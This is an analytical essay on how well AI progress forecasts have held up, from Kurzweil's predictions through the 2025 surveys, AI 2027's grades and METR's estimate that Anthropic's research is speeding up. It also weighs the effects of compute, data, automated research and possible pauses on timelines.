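IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that Kurzweil counted 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Counting those 13 as wrong lowers his score to 82%, so generous deadlines explain only a small part of the gap between the score he gave himself and the volunteers' score.

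Disagreement about the facts explains some of the rest. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he defended the prediction by claiming that "many if not most" chips at the time were three-dimensional. A 2008 market study projected that such chips would make up only about 6% of the market outside computer memory even by 2015.

When a forecast is vaguely worded, its score can depend on how it is read. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages. He defended this by pointing to smartphone apps that appeared at the end of 2009, which is a loose reading of "commonly". He had also predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes. Some existed, and he replied to critics that he had never said they would be common.

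Ray Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the environment. Taken literally, the prediction failed. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers did, it was true, but arguably it was already true in 2005, when BlackBerrys and other smartphones were on sale. A prediction this ambiguous can attract attention as a bold claim and later be easily defended as a modest one.

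The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Suppose a forecaster makes eight separate predictions that come true and four linked ones that all fail because the first fails. The score is 8 out of 12 (67%) if every prediction counts separately, or 8 out of 9 (89%) if the linked ones count as a single mistake. Armstrong found 172 predictions for 2009 in a book where Kurzweil counted 108.

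Some of these choices helped Kurzweil. *Assessing Kurzweil* told volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would count as true. A forecaster can raise his score under that rule by adding safe statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and then that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half marks for the pair even though the intelligent roads were not in use. But some volunteers may not have known about technologies that already existed, which would have lowered his score unfairly.

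Kurzweil has also claimed 127 correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that people often repeat this figure, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. The volunteers' scores seem to be repeated less often.

### Forecasts for 2025

Newer forecasts are easier to score because most name a test and a date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

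| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
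| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median respondent forecast the benchmark scores well, and was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Those two forecasts are less impressive than the starting values make them look. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so many respondents could start from the higher number.

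They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But a respondent who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only about $19 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern, predicting more than three times the level it reached.

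### Forecasts for 2026, and a check on Todd's scores

Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with results up to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. According to Todd, readers would have been fairly accurate if they had assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

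Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could also grade his own forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Only his revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, may prove too high.

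Several of Todd's figures agree with other records. His FrontierMath figure for the end of 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's result of 40.7%. He says most panellists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and the panel's median expert gave 3.4 hours when the institute asked in April. He also says *AI 2027* had its leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. The scenario's figures are $18 billion for late 2025 and $55 billion for the end of 2026, and steady growth between them passes $38 billion at about the start of September.

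His conclusion is too broad. The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey was too high on one test, about right on two and too low on two, so not everyone underestimated the progress of 2025. He also agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years earlier, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. The problem, Navier–Stokes, concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He regards this as a serious error, though one surprise doesn't prove he was badly calibrated, because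 7% forecasts should come true about one time in fourteen.

### *AI 2027* after its first year

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The report gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%.

That figure depends on how they averaged. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower, category-based figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought should not dominate the result.

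Progress on individual measures was uneven. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The 66% figure uses the originally published curve, which the authors later found contained an error, and the 104% figure uses a curve from the same model without the error.

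They then projected the 65% pace forward. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, and at 65% of the pace this would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. The same arithmetic with the median prediction's 84% gives roughly May 2027 to the middle of 2028. A later update, which Todd cites, put the pace at 70% to 90%. Their own forecasts also moved back and forth. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 when they published the grades and mid-2028 by April.

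A pace measured in 2025 may not apply to 2027, because the fast part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project found that this speed-up was behind the scenario. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, mainly because it had since decided that the original estimate was too high. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could have accepted nearly all of the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 and disagreed only about later years.

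### The calibration problem

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, because even a bad forecaster can be right a few times in a row. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

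The survey for 2025 included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI dropped the rating for persuasion, so nobody could score that question. The median answers to the other three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is

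(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. It would be silly to conclude that these forecasters know nothing about AI risk, since a single different outcome would have changed the score a great deal. It takes a few dozen questions to tell reliably whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely really happen 70% of the time or only half the time.

The arrival of superintelligence is a single event that has not happened, so no forecast of its date has come true. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their record on other questions for credibility.

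Records on short-range questions are a poor substitute for records on long-range ones, because people who disagree about the distant date often agree about next year. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted 2025 outcomes slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. If two views predict the results equally well, then by Bayes' rule the results don't change the odds between them. One reason forecasters can agree about the near term but not about HLMI is that they interpret the tests differently. Two people can both expect FrontierMath scores to rise quickly, while only one of them thinks a high score brings HLMI much closer.

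Surveys of AI researchers show a similar disconnect between forecasts for a specific skill and forecasts for human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date for an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI moved only from 2058 to 2060.

Deadlines also make forecasts hard to score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is confident that something will happen by 7 July, but it happens on 14 July. A right-or-wrong score penalizes her heavily, though most people would say she was close. Similarly, if human-level AI arrives in 2031, a forecaster who said 2029 will deserve more credit than one who said 2060. Scoring each forecaster's whole range of probabilities would reflect that difference.

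As with Kurzweil's date of 2029, the forecasters who turn out to be right will attract attention, and some of them will have been lucky. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the survey for 2025, and her long experience makes it unlikely that this was all luck. Yet within weeks she found that her January 2026 predictions were much too conservative. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted AI's recent success in mathematics, a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" at the time. Schmidt deserves credit, but we could assess his judgement better if we also knew how many of his other forecasts had failed.

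The recent run of underestimates is also weaker evidence than it appears from the number of missed forecasts. Todd traces many of his errors to the question of whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate. He often assumed something in between. Progress stayed fast, so his forecasts for mathematics and programming were both too low. Both would probably have been too high if it had slowed, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to several. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected this mistake at the end of 2025. A forecaster who now moves every date earlier to make up for the errors of 2025 may therefore be correcting a mistake that others have already fixed.

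## What could bend the trends

AI models improve because companies buy more chips, gather more data and find better ways to train them. Capability has risen with time because these inputs have grown fairly steadily, so an extrapolated date is only as reliable as its assumptions about the inputs. Todd, for example, could not have known from his trend line whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

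### Spending that outgrows the economy

The computation in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, while the amount that a dollar buys has grown only about 1.5-fold. Higher spending has to supply the rest, so it must rise about 2.4-fold a year. (Longer training runs can help a little, but nobody wants to spend ten years training one model.)

The cost of training runs cannot keep growing this fast for long in an economy that grows by 3% a year. If a training run costs $10 billion now, its successor in four years would cost about $300 billion. That is 1% of US GDP, the level at which Cotra expected spending to stop growing faster than the economy. In just over nine years, a single run would cost as much as the entire US GDP.

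Computing power will keep growing after spending levels off, because chips will still get cheaper, but it will double about every 19 months instead of every six and a half months. The effect on capability depends on whether algorithms keep improving about threefold a year or slow down along with computing. The table assumes that the time horizon now doubles every four months and lengthens in step with effective compute.

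| Case | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising 2.4-fold a year | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Spending levels off, algorithms keep their pace | 6 months | 5.2 years |
| Spending levels off, algorithms slow in proportion | 12 months | 10 years |

How soon spending levels off depends on the returns investors expect, which can change quickly. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi mentions a market drop in November so steep that President Trump intervened.

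The supply of good training text is also limited. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people. Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote, or let them practise on problems with checkable answers. Practice works best when a computer can check the answers, as with programs and formal proofs, so a shortage of human text might slow progress in law or management while progress in mathematics continued.

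METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic this autumn. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

### Whether present methods lack something essential

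More computing and data help only if today's methods can turn them into the missing abilities. Yann LeCun thinks that current systems cannot reason properly about causes and lack world models, which are internal representations of how things behave and respond to actions. He has proposed a different design. Gary Marcus is also worried about current designs, and he doubts that deep learning in general can go much further. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4.

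If they are right, the trends on tests could continue without ever leading to human-level intelligence. That wouldn't necessarily mean human-level AI is far away. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 post in which LeCun said it would take "several years if not a decade", earlier than the median date in the latest survey of AI researchers.

A stronger version of the objection is that today's systems also cannot invent the designs that would replace them. People would then have to make the breakthrough, and using AI to speed up AI research would mostly refine a method that cannot produce machines more intelligent than humans.

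Both sides expect benchmark scores to rise, so rising scores don't count against either version. Sarma and colleagues suggest testing whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more do well on problems unlike their training data, on questions of cause and effect, and on long, multi-step tasks. The objection would gain support if performance on these stayed brittle despite far more computation.

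The record so far is mixed. Todd argued in March 2025 that initial training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for running agents would all keep delivering gains through 2028, and so far they have. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof is evidence that these systems can produce new technical ideas, which counts against the stronger version of LeCun and Marcus's claim, although Alpöge chose the approach. But the best models still make mistakes when someone rewords an elementary question. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is generalising or recombining what it has seen, so a critic can always attribute a success to recombination. LeCun and Marcus could make their claim easier to check by naming, in advance, tasks they think no scaled-up version of today's models will do.

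### AI that does AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would accelerate the trends. Whether it happens depends on how quickly research capacity grows compared with the difficulty of further progress.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and making the software twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency will usually take more work than the last, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If each takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in 75% of the time, and the doublings come faster and faster. If each takes twice as much work, the pace stays the same. If each takes three times as much, it also takes 1.5 times as long, and progress keeps slowing.

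Gains in AI can add to research capacity, which can lead to further gains. This loop sustains itself only if each gain increases research capacity at least as much as it increases the difficulty of the next one.

The need for experiments makes this condition harder to meet, because ten times as many researchers sharing a fixed stock of computers do not get ten times as much done. In a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) that gives labour and experiments equal importance, doubling the researchers multiplies their output by only about 1.41 (the square root of two). The loop can then keep going only if each doubling takes no more than about 1.41 times as much work as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings would take with a fixed stock of computers if the first took six months.

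| Extra work for each new doubling | Only researchers matter | Experiments matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 15 months | 32 months |
| 1.5 times | 23 months | 6.6 years |
| 2 times | 5 years | 37 years |
| 3 times | 57 years | Over 800 years |

The longest times are unrealistic because new chips would revive progress long before then. Whether progress explodes or fizzles out depends on small differences in two numbers that researchers can estimate only roughly. So what Sarma and colleagues call the "persistent bottleneck" position remains possible. It holds that superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after fully automated research.

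### What the companies' figures measure

The best evidence on whether AI has started speeding up its own development comes from four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

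The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

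This result is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. It also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

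Outsiders also can't check the reasons for the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR also needs the company's permission to do such work at all.

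In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work. They said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so Anthropic's staff are probably right that they are faster, but the speedup could be far smaller than 12 times.

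The 12-fold and twofold figures may still be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubled pace requires a much larger gain in labour:

1. Capability grows through both physical computing and better algorithms. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra speed. With computing growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms threefold, doubling the overall pace means that algorithms must improve about 3.2 times as fast. (Cotra uses a range of two to three.)
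2. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing for experiments has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of that number, or about tenfold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The same calculation gives a labour gain of less than threefold for a pace of 1.3 and about 28-fold for a pace of 3. So the match with the staff's 12-fold figure is encouraging for Cotra's account, but it could easily be a coincidence.

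Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on these measurements. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold for automated research. The range around the estimate is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company's speedup is above or below two.

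Less is public about the other companies. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. According to *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, OpenAI has rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training. No published measurement like METR's supports these company statements.

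Naam finds that AI's ability to do real research tasks at OpenAI has grown slowly, but he used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released enough. He and METR may therefore both be right about the companies they studied. AI could also save researchers a great deal of time on short tasks while barely getting better at finishing long ones. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

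### The forecasts that moved in November

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and several forecasters changed their dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

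They estimate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then projected the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
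| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their earlier model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they rest heavily on Anthropic's figures, so a mistake in those would move most of them together.

The February date is also doubtful because, before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Suppose a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it isn't. The chance then rises from 4% to only about 29%, so a forecaster who trusted the model should still suspect that METR's estimate is too high. A forecaster who thinks the model was wrong has less reason to trust the runs that remain after filtering.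 Lifland and colleagues look for what went wrong with the model, but call that analysis highly preliminary.

Their forecasts have also changed widely. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one member of the group describes moving his median for AI that surpasses top experts to 2033 in July 2025, and to 2035 that November. A year later, he gives it close to an even chance of arriving before 2028. Revising a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but one that can move seven years earlier in twelve months could also move later again.

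Others changed their forecasts less, or had expected the news. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Some of the apparent acceleration this autumn also came from newly visible data. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than Anthropic's earlier 1.7 partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

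Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, reached a similar view in a series of lectures. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. He also thinks companies should probably slow down now.

### Deciding to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. But companies kept building models. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, and OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in November.

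After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Such an agreement needs a way to measure progress. According to thezvi, OpenAI published in late November how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and it falls as initial training improves. A limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what companies gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

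How far a pause moves the date depends on what stops. At a doubling time of four months, AI reaches year-long software tasks in August 2028. Suppose that something stops for the whole of 2027:

| What stops | What continues | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All AI development | Nothing | August 2029 |
| Growth in computing | Better algorithms | Early 2029 |
| Large training runs | Better algorithms and new data centres | August 2028 or slightly later |
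| Public releases | All development | August 2028, but outsiders find out later |

Only a complete halt delays the date by a full year. If companies stop only large training runs, they can catch up in 2028 by using the algorithms and chips that accumulate in the meantime. A halt at one company also causes less delay than a halt at all of them. If the leader is six months ahead and stops for a year, a rival reaches that point first, six months later than the leader would have.

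### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts also influence the decisions they depend on. Chipmakers used Moore's law to set targets for their engineers, which helped keep it true. Similarly, an investor who believes AI will automate most office work by 2030 will pay for more data centres, making that date more likely. Sarma and colleagues think models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment.

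A frightening forecast can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a pause in development, and a 10% chance if governments impose one. If she thinks a pause has a 10% chance, her overall forecast is 55%. If her warning then persuades enough people to raise the chance of a pause to 40%, her forecast falls to 40%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. If the pause happens and no such system arrives in 2027, anyone who checks only the date will count her original forecast against her, even though she may have been right about what would have happened without a pause.

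She can avoid this by publishing the two conditional forecasts along with the chance of a pause. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts of this kind because they also show governments what difference a decision would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, partly does this by describing its dates as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which clearly excludes a complete halt, but it is unclear whether it also excludes a year in which companies train smaller models or hold back releases.

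A more useful forecast would list its assumptions about growth in spending, computing and algorithms and about how much AI speeds up research, along with the decisions that would invalidate it. For example, a forecast that AI will complete year-long tasks by August 2028 might assume that training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. If compute only doubled in 2027, readers would know by the start of 2028 that the date was probably too early.
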